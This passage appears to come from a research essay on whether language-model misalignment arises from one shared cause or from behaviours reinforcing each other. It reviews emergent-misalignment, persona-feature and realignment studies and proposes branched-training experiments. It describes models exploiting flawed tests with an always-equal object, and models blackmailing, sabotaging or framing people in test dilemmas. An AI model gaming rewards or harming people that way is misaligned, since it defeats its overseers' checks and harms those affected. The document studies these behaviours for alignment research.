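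The overall rates in Qwen could come from a common cause, if a shared tendency formed early and became visible later. But several separate tendencies that each grew slightly stronger would produce the same overall rates.

Comparing the accounts requires knowing whether the eight categories worsened together or in sequence. If a single factor with constant loadings drives them all, their scores should stay in roughly the same proportions as the misalignment grows. If they reinforce each other through sparse links, those closest to the trained behaviour should worsen first. Schreiber and Goldstein report only the combined score at each checkpoint, even in their appendices. They could break down their existing data by category without new training, but with only 90 completions per category at each checkpoint, the curves would be noisy.

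They do provide a second measure, accuracy on TruthfulQA. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs and general alignment in seven, but both fell significantly in only five. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about four overlaps across the 23 or so runs. A strong common cause should produce more overlap than we see, and so should strong mutual reinforcement. However, sorting continuous changes into significant and nonsignificant ones makes any association look weaker, and with so few runs we could easily miss a moderate one.

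Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task worsen first, and that truthfulness is closer to insecure code than general alignment is. The five runs in which both fell don't support this order:

| Run | Last step without significant misalignment | Last step without a significant fall in truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 |
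| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 32 |

General alignment fell first in three runs, truthfulness fell first in one, and the remaining run was a tie. In two of the three runs where general alignment fell first, it led by only about one checkpoint. These data are not enough to establish which behaviour generally falls first, let alone whether one affects the other.

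The late onset also disappeared when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead. All 12 became misaligned, and on average only 39% of the improvement in training loss had occurred by the last safe checkpoint. (This is a different scale from the 93%, which measures skill at the task.) Truthfulness fell in seven models. The researchers could date both changes in six models. Alignment fell first in five of these and at the same time as truthfulness in the other.

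If one persona drove both behaviours with a fixed delay between them, the order in which they appear should not depend on the training data. If the behaviours instead reinforce each other (mutualism), the order can change, because the effects spread from whatever the training rewards. But several of the test sentences concern human safety, so medical training could also have affected the alignment score directly. A common-cause model that included this direct effect would fit equally well.

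Schreiber and Goldstein compare their results with a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, which divided the effects of fine-tuning into phases. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked first and alignment deteriorated last, about 97% of the way through training. Changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. We would expect this order if a persona causes the misalignment, if the persona is one of several tendencies that reinforce each other, or if style is easier to change.

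An internal common cause should at least move in the same direction as the behaviours it drives. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no such pattern in models that were repeatedly made misaligned and then realigned. Their internal representations drifted back and forth whether alignment was improving or getting worse. However, overall drift is a crude measure and could miss a change in one specific feature. The paper also found that minor properties of the training data strongly affected the misalignment, so results from a single dataset may not generalise.

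### Learning to exploit a reward

Reinforcement learning can also cause misbehaviour to spread. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that wider misalignment appeared as a model learned to exploit flaws in its reward on coding tasks. A general drive for reward might have caused both behaviours, or cheating on tests might have strengthened deception and sabotage. The simultaneous rise does not favour either explanation, because both behaviours could also have increased as training progressed.

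Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes that appear in models before they start cheating. They rewarded models for passing a flawed set of programming tests. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. In their main experiment, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

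At each checkpoint, the researchers also asked the model about a fixed set of solutions and scored three abilities. The model improved first at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit those tests. All three scores rose before cheating became frequent. Among checkpoints with little cheating, those with higher scores were followed by more cheating, and the scores also correlated with misalignment on unrelated tests.

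That last correlation is weak evidence because it treats successive checkpoints as independent cases. The order in which the behaviours appear is more informative, but a model can hardly exploit a flaw on purpose before it can recognise one. The results therefore show that a prerequisite skill comes first, but not whether the cheating causes the wider misalignment or something else causes both.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), another study of reward exploitation, avoids treating repeated measurements as independent by reducing each run to one score from its final checkpoint. It compares groups of four or five runs, for which the smallest possible p-value was 0.008. That is enough runs to detect a large difference between training methods, but it would be too few to study how behaviours correlate. With five runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

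### A precursor that does not guarantee the ability

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used many more runs to study a simpler question. The ability studied was copying, which means predicting "B" when a text contains "A B" and then "A" again. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, normally develop this ability after forming a component that attends to the previous word. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each one acquired the component and the ability.

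The time when the component appeared closely predicted when the ability would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, which appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe used the first 15 runs to calculate a 300-step forecast interval, and the ability appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs.

Researchers already know that the copying circuit uses the earlier component's output, so the component influences the circuit. The correlation alone would not have shown this, because runs that simply learn faster would also reach both milestones sooner.

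Two of Howe's results fit this common-cause explanation. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs as well as the component did (0.977), although it gave only 50 steps of warning. Across 80 runs with various designs, the precursor appeared at a fairly constant 84% of the time taken to acquire the ability, as expected if the same factor set the timing of both. However, the slow improvement in copying before the sudden jump did not predict the timing (−0.03), so faster runs were not ahead on everything.

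Repetition in the training text was also a common cause of the component and the ability. When Howe removed all repetition, so that copying had no use, neither formed in any of 10 runs.

Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous word was useful even without copying. In 10 runs where copying could not develop, the component appeared every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. An investigator who had seen only the ordinary runs would have wrongly predicted copying in all 10. Howe fixed the forecast by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and ranked the 10 successful runs perfectly.

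Flattery might likewise come before deception in every run, and the two might appear early in the same runs, even if flattery would develop just as fully with deception blocked. No published study of misaligned behaviour includes runs with a behaviour blocked, apart from controls such as training on secure code, which remove the original cause of all the misbehaviour at once.

Howe also found that the component came before the ability in seven public model series from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. This confirms the usual order, but not the forecast for individual runs. The five Pythia series all acquired the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, with only one run per design.

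### Information that models contain but do not use

Xun studied the delay between internal changes and behaviour in Pythia models of six sizes, at eight checkpoints each. The tests were simple questions with designated answers, some with distracting or misleading material added. The three things Xun measured developed at different speeds.

By step 1,000, a simple classifier could read the relevant information from the internal activity of models of every size almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest model's own output was slower to separate the answers correctly. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

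For the third, Xun pushed the internal activity in the direction the classifier had used, to see whether the output would change to match. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the effect fell within the usual range for random pushes. Four of the other five effects were in the opposite direction to the one expected, all within the first 2,000 steps. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so these exceptions are not strong evidence of anything.

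An investigator using only the first two measures might conclude that the internal information drives the behaviour, because it seems to precede the behaviour by tens of thousands of steps. The third measure doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out an influence either, because the best direction for reading the information may not be the one the model uses. Measurement noise was about eight times greater in the largest model than in the smallest.

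The early lead is also hard to interpret because Xun's first checkpoint was at step 1,000, when the classifier was already near its ceiling. The results therefore do not show how much of the information came from training and how much the model carried over from the wording of the question. A smaller test on OLMo 2 models found the same order of development, with weaker effects.

Xun and Howe each studied one ability or type of information at a time, so neither study tests whether several behaviours share a cause. Both do show that a consistent order of changes during training proves little about whether the earlier change causes the later one. In Xun's study, the earlier change had almost no detectable effect on the later one, and in Howe's, the earlier change could occur without the later one.

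### Shared phases and small differences

Language models go through similar phases of training even when their designs differ. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints, including 1,314 from models trained for the study with three architectures and six seeds each. Early in training, the models' predictions follow how common each word is. They then follow how often it comes after the previous word, then after the previous two words, and so on up to sequences of five words. As the predictions begin to follow longer sequences, they follow shorter ones less closely.

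A fixed sequence like this can occur even if the earlier stages don't affect the later ones. Every model may learn word frequencies before five-word sequences just because word frequencies are simpler to learn.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports results for 54 checkpoints from a single pretraining run. All the benchmarks improved from the first five checkpoints to the last five, though at different rates. This shared rise cannot show whether the improvements have one cause or reinforce each other. Differences between runs might, but they are often small. In the models trained by Michaelov and colleagues, the probabilities that different runs assigned to the same words correlated at 0.93 or more at every step from 80 onwards, even across architectures. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise concluded that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

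The correlation of 0.93 was calculated from predictions for tens of thousands of ordinary words, and most of the variation comes from some words being much more predictable than others. Two runs could therefore produce models that agree closely on these words but differ in behaviours such as deception, or in how they respond to a user who asks for flattery.

Small differences in timing can also produce large but temporary correlations. At step 6,500, some of Howe's runs could already copy and others could not, although all 30 acquired the ability within a fairly short period. If a second ability appeared in the same period, and runs' acquisition times for the two abilities correlated at 0.8 because some runs learn faster, then pass/fail scores for the two would correlate at about 0.59 when half the runs had each ability. Before any run has either ability, and after every run has both, the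 scores do not vary between runs and so cannot correlate.

The correlation would therefore appear, peak and disappear even if neither ability affected the other. In van der Maas and colleagues' simulated mutualism population, the correlation also peaks in mid-development. To separate the two cases, researchers could analyse when each run acquires each ability as well as its scores at fixed checkpoints, adjusting for how fast each run learns overall.

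### Why successive releases are not a developmental series

Studying change over time seems cheaper with released models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer grouped models into four periods by release date and calculated the general factor in each, using tests of knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
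|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to a period when every developer was training larger models in much the same way, and the fall to specialisation, for example in step-by-step reasoning. The fall resembles what developmental psychologists call differentiation.

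The samples are too small to establish the trend. Scores from three models can vary in only two independent directions, so the first component must explain at least 50% of the variance in the first period. In the last period, which has four models, it must explain at least a third. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any relationship, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. This would happen more often with four models, so the final 64% is compatible with no general factor.

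The earlier fall is uncertain too. For any one pair of tests, chance could easily produce a drop from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models for a statistical test, but treats a second eigenvalue above 1 as a hint of a second factor in both the first and last periods. These eigenvalues seem to be inflated, because they are n/(n − 1) times those in the paper's appendix, where n is the number of models. Correcting for this lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83 in the first period, which removes the hint there, and from 1.88 to 1.41 in the last.

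Ceiling effects could also lower the later correlations, because the best models came to score above 90% on some tests. Progress over time raises correlations, because newer models tend to be better at everything. On a slightly different set of five tests, removing the linear effect of release date from 19 models' scores reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

Larger samples would fix some of these problems, but comparing releases would still not show how a single model develops. Both accounts concern changes within an individual, so testing them requires scores from the same model at different times. Krakauer's periods contain different models, so they don't provide those scores.

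Successive versions with the same product name have a similar problem, because a developer may change the architecture, size, data and training methods at once. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of trust benchmarks across four lines of open models, warns that such releases are not controlled variants and that its results do not identify a causal mechanism. Developers also use earlier results to choose what to improve next. If one company concentrates on programming and another on mathematics, the correlation between the two abilities across companies can fall, even if progress in each still helps the other during every model's training.

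## Changing one behaviour in mid-training

In branched training, an investigator copies a checkpoint, changes one behaviour in some of the copies, and continues training them all in the same way. The copies were identical before the change, so any later difference between the groups comes from the change or from chance. In unaltered runs, a common cause can produce the same lagged effects as one behaviour influencing another, so the investigator cannot tell the two apart from those effects alone.

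To test whether flattery increases deception, an investigator could make 40 copies of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. Twenty get extra training on conversations in which the assistant flatters the user, and the other 20 get the same amount of training on neutral conversations. All 40 then continue with the original data, rewards and learning-rate schedule. At each later checkpoint, the investigator tests every copy for flattery, deception and the rest of the battery, and compares the two groups' averages.

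Under mutualism, the extra flattery should gradually increase the behaviours it supports, and then the behaviours those support. Under the common-cause account, the other behaviours should stay the same if the extra training affected only flattery, but if it changed the common cause, every behaviour should move in proportion to its loading on that cause.

### How far and how fast a change spreads

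In the 16-process model with all links at 0.05, for example, raising one process's resource limit, K, by 1 raises that process's final level by 1.14 and the final level of each of the other 15 by 0.19. Without links, the increases would be 1 and 0. These figures come from the formula for the final levels, (I − M)⁻¹K, in which the inverse matrix has 1.143 on its diagonal and 0.190 everywhere else when the links are 0.05.

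The changed process gains the extra 0.14 because the others improve and strengthen it in turn. Each of the other processes gains 0.19, of which only 0.06 comes directly from the changed process. The remaining 0.13 comes from the other 14, which have also improved.

The table gives the approximate time course of a small change made after growth ends, scaled to a rise of 1 in K. The values follow from the model's equations, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

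| Time since the change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed process | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Each other process | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At time 1, the changed process has completed more than half of its rise, while the others have completed less than a tenth of theirs. An investigator who stopped testing then could easily conclude that the behaviours were unrelated.

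The change also has to last. Final levels in the equations do not depend on current ones, so if the extra training raises only the current level of flattery, the rise fades as training continues. A one-off rise of 1 would increase each of the other processes by at most 0.03 before everything returned to its earlier level. In a language model, K would correspond to how far the data and rewards support a behaviour on their own, so it is safer to keep a little flattering material in one group's training until the end, and the same amount of neutral material in the other's.

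Branched training needs fewer runs than a study of unaltered runs because the investigator can make the change large. If all the behaviours are linked equally strongly, raising one eventually raises each of the others by a sixth as much. Extra training that raises flattery by three standard deviations (measured across separate runs) would therefore raise the others by half a standard deviation. Copies of a late checkpoint vary less than separate runs. If their variance is 18% as large, about a dozen copies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect on any one of the other behaviours, assuming accurate tests and enough time for the change to spread.

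When each process is linked to only a few others, a change spreads unevenly. In the circle described earlier, where each process directly strengthens only its two neighbours, raising one K by 1 raises that process by 1.51, its neighbours by 0.68, the next pair by 0.31, and the process on the opposite side by only 0.005.

### When the training also moves a shared cause

The main difficulty is that extra training on flattery may change more than flattery. For instance, it might strengthen a general drive to please graders, which would increase the other behaviours even if flattery itself had no effect on them.

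Final levels cannot always be used to tell whether behaviours share a cause or reinforce each other. Suppose there are no links between the behaviours, but the extra training shifts a common cause enough to raise all 16 by 0.19, and also raises the part specific to flattery by 0.95. Flattery ends 1.14 higher and the other behaviours end 0.19 higher. Mutualism with equal links between behaviours would produce exactly the same increases.

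Changing only one behaviour may be hard. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes an attempt to make one narrow fine-tuning do less damage to general alignment. The researchers varied the learning schedule, but found no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

Timing provides one check, because a shift in a common cause should usually affect all the behaviours at once, while coupling needs further training to take effect. The investigator should therefore keep the extra training short, test every behaviour immediately afterwards, and treat only later growth in the difference as possible coupling. This check can fail if the common cause takes longer to affect some behaviours than others.

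The control group's training also needs to match the treatment group's in amount, format and variety. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad material from four subjects and measured the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rise was 128.2 after the bad material and 115.2 after an equally varied set of harmless material, so about 90% of the apparent effect did not depend on the material being bad. But 26.9% of the answers the models wrote were misaligned after the bad material, compared with 1.0% after the harmless material.

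Another control is to change the same behaviour in several ways, such as with example conversations, rewards and documents about how the assistant behaves. Each method probably has its own side effects. Under mutualism, an equal and lasting change in flattery should have the same later effects however the investigator produced it. If the later effects depend on the method, side effects probably cause at least part of them.

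It also helps to change different behaviours in turn. If the effects spread only because training accidentally moves one common cause, the untrained behaviours should move in the same proportions whichever behaviour the investigator trained. Under sparse mutualism, each change should mainly affect the behaviours directly linked to the trained one. If all behaviours are linked equally, the two accounts again predict the same pattern.

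Finally, an investigator can try to hold a suspected common cause constant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a version of this that adds a second objective to harmful fine-tuning. When the model answers questionnaires as various personas, this objective keeps its answers close to the original ones.

### Training one ability in people

Psychologists have tried for decades to raise general ability by training people on particular tasks. They distinguish near transfer (improvement on closely related tasks) from far transfer (improvement on loosely related ones). Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, covering working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. The training produced near transfer. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before adjustment,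 but 0.00 after correcting for publication bias and including only comparisons with active control groups, which do some other activity instead of the training.

If training improves only specific skills, the common-cause account predicts zero far transfer. Mutualism with equal links predicts that other abilities will eventually gain a sixth as much as the trained one, or 0.05 standard deviations for a lasting gain of 0.3. The published variances imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, so an effect of 0.05 would probably have shown up in the summary.

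The predicted effect is much smaller if practice raises an ability's current level but not its (mainly biological) resource limit. By the calculation above, a temporary gain of 0.3 would raise other abilities by no more than 0.01, which no existing study could detect. Some evidence suggests that gains fade. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a meta-analysis of people with mild cognitive impairment, found no near transfer 12 weeks or more after training ended (−0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.18). This finding is based on only four trials.

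Supporters of mutualism expected weak transfer. In their original paper, van der Maas and colleagues warned that changing a single variable in a complex system often achieves little. They gave the example of lakes, where removing most of the fish sometimes clears the water better than reducing the fertiliser that probably made it cloudy. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues added that weak and sparse links are enough to make all the abilities correlate positively.

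One-way links explain the lack of far transfer better than sparse links do. Sparse links, as in the circle, allow near transfer without far transfer, but processes on opposite sides of the circle have a correlation of only 0.02. Working memory correlates highly with the general factor, yet training it does not raise general ability. With one-way links, if a third ability helps two others to develop, those two will correlate even though training either of them does nothing for the other. Training the third should help both. Gobet and Sala found no real differences in far transfer among the kinds of training, so none of the abilities trained so far seems to play this role.

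Weak far transfer therefore counts against strong, equal links, but less against sparse ones. Some researchers also dispute that far transfer is weak. *We Can Boost IQ* describes experiments in which people practised two intelligence tests at the same time for eight sessions. They improved on every part of the tasks, and their scores on tests of fluid intelligence came to share more variance. Either mutual reinforcement or a common cause, such as better control of attention, could explain these results.

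Schooling is a longer intervention, and it seems to raise particular abilities rather than g directly. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that this is evidence against education acting on a general trait, but is unsurprising under mutualism, where abilities correlate because they influence one another. However, not every version of mutualism fits this finding. If all abilities influence one another equally, raising a few raises all the others by the same amount, which would appear partly as a rise in g in a statistical model.

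### Changing persona features

In language models, researchers can alter a suspected common cause directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, most of them fine-tuned on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components called features. From 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning, then chose the ten that most increased misaligned answers when artificially strengthened.

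The most effective feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and pushing activity the opposite way suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This method, called steering, changes a model's activity while it answers, without further training. One behaviour therefore cannot have strengthened another over time, so these results are evidence for shared causes inside the finished model.

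The results are also evidence against a single cause, which should have produced the same mixture of bad behaviours whichever of the ten features was steered. Steering the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another, and none matched the effect of any one feature.

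Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Bad behaviours may therefore be connected because some fictional characters have many vices at once, rather than because the behaviours reinforced each other during fine-tuning.

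Nadaf altered a suspected cause both during and after training. The Qwen model read identical text attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. Nadaf used the difference in the model's internal activity to extract a subspace, which is defined by a small set of directions. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the extracted subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

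However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf's score for learning the task fell from 0.90 to zero, although part of the fall is automatic because the score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the accounts. Blocking a common cause would stop the misalignment, but so would preventing the trained behaviour from developing, since it could not then spread.

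Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. If the subspace were the only cause and the removal were fully effective, no misalignment should have remained. The rest might come from tendencies that had developed separately by then, which would be consistent with mutualism, or the removal may work less well at that stage.

Nadaf calculated the effect of the first training step, before any behaviour had time to influence another. A step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. This suggests that a connection already existed inside the model. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and after 375 steps the insecure version did not produce more misaligned answers than the educational one.

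Other results from the same study fit both accounts. Training on bad financial advice made misaligned medical answers more likely, and training on bad medical advice had a smaller effect of the same kind on financial answers. Learning to give one kind of bad advice could have directly made the other more likely, or both kinds of training could have strengthened the same persona.

### Reversing misalignment

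Wang and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and retrained it on good examples. Only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned after 35 steps on secure code, and 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. In a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some kinds were not back to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

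We would expect roughly this pattern from a shared cause plus a part specific to each behaviour. Training on health advice, which has little to do with insecure code, quickly reduced many kinds of misbehaviour but reduced the original habit of writing insecure code less. Mutualism could explain the result only if the behaviours influenced each other within a few dozen training steps. Testing each behaviour at every step might show whether health advice improved before the rest.

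Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) later measured how far retraining reverses different signs of misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, they trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions of the same material. At each stage they scored, from 0 to 1, how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models chose harmful options when asked what they would prefer to do, and how harmful the models rated themselves.

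| Average over three model sizes | Misaligned | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: harmful answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: harmful intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In the trivia models, stated intentions recovered almost fully after retraining, but harmful answers did not. A single cause with constant loadings should have reversed the same fraction of each change. But the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten answers to each question, which exaggerates any remaining harmfulness. If a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, at least one of ten will be harmful about 65% of the time. The largest trivia model recovered well, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18, so most of the gap comes from the two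 smaller ones. The smallest code model was an exception among the code models, as its harmfulness rose slightly after retraining, from 0.21 to 0.23.

Across 15 models, the three measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90, which Vaugrante and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared alignment state. Correlations this high are unsurprising in a sample that deliberately combines normal, misaligned and retrained models. The retraining changed all three measures at once, and the researchers tested the models only at the end of each stage, so the results fit both a shared cause and mutual reinforcement. The study does show that a model's description of itself can improve much more than its behaviour, so self-reports are a risky way to check whether a branch has changed.

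### Improving one test without improving the rest

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the control, which is to change one behaviour in several ways. Its tests put Anthropic's Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

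The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained to give advice also had the best overall result in separate automated audits, where training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment.

If behaving well in such dilemmas quickly improved other behaviours, both models should have improved in the audits. The comparison is therefore evidence against strong, fast coupling from this behaviour to the others. It provides little evidence about slow coupling, because the researchers audited the models without a further period of identical training. The test-like examples may also have taught the model how to handle one recognisable kind of scenario without changing its general willingness to do harm. In that case, there was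 no real change that could have spread to other behaviours.

The success of the advice training is consistent with three explanations. The training may have strengthened a shared cause, such as a general habit of ethical reasoning. It may have improved ethical reasoning, which then supported other good behaviours through coupling. Or it may have changed many behaviours directly, because the conversations drew on all parts of the document that sets out how Claude should act.

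Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is close to branched training. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which they had trained on documents about Claude's intended character, and put all four through the same reinforcement learning. The advantages from the documents lasted until the end of reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that two models could end up with different values after identical alignment training if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

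Both experiments show that an early change can survive later training or alter its effects, so branches need not converge. But the documents described a whole character and probably changed many behaviours at once. Either a shared cause or behaviours that reinforced one another could have preserved the differences. To test mutualism, researchers would use the same design but change only one behaviour before the common stage of training. They would then check whether the branches, which at first did not differ in other behaviours, grew apart in them later.
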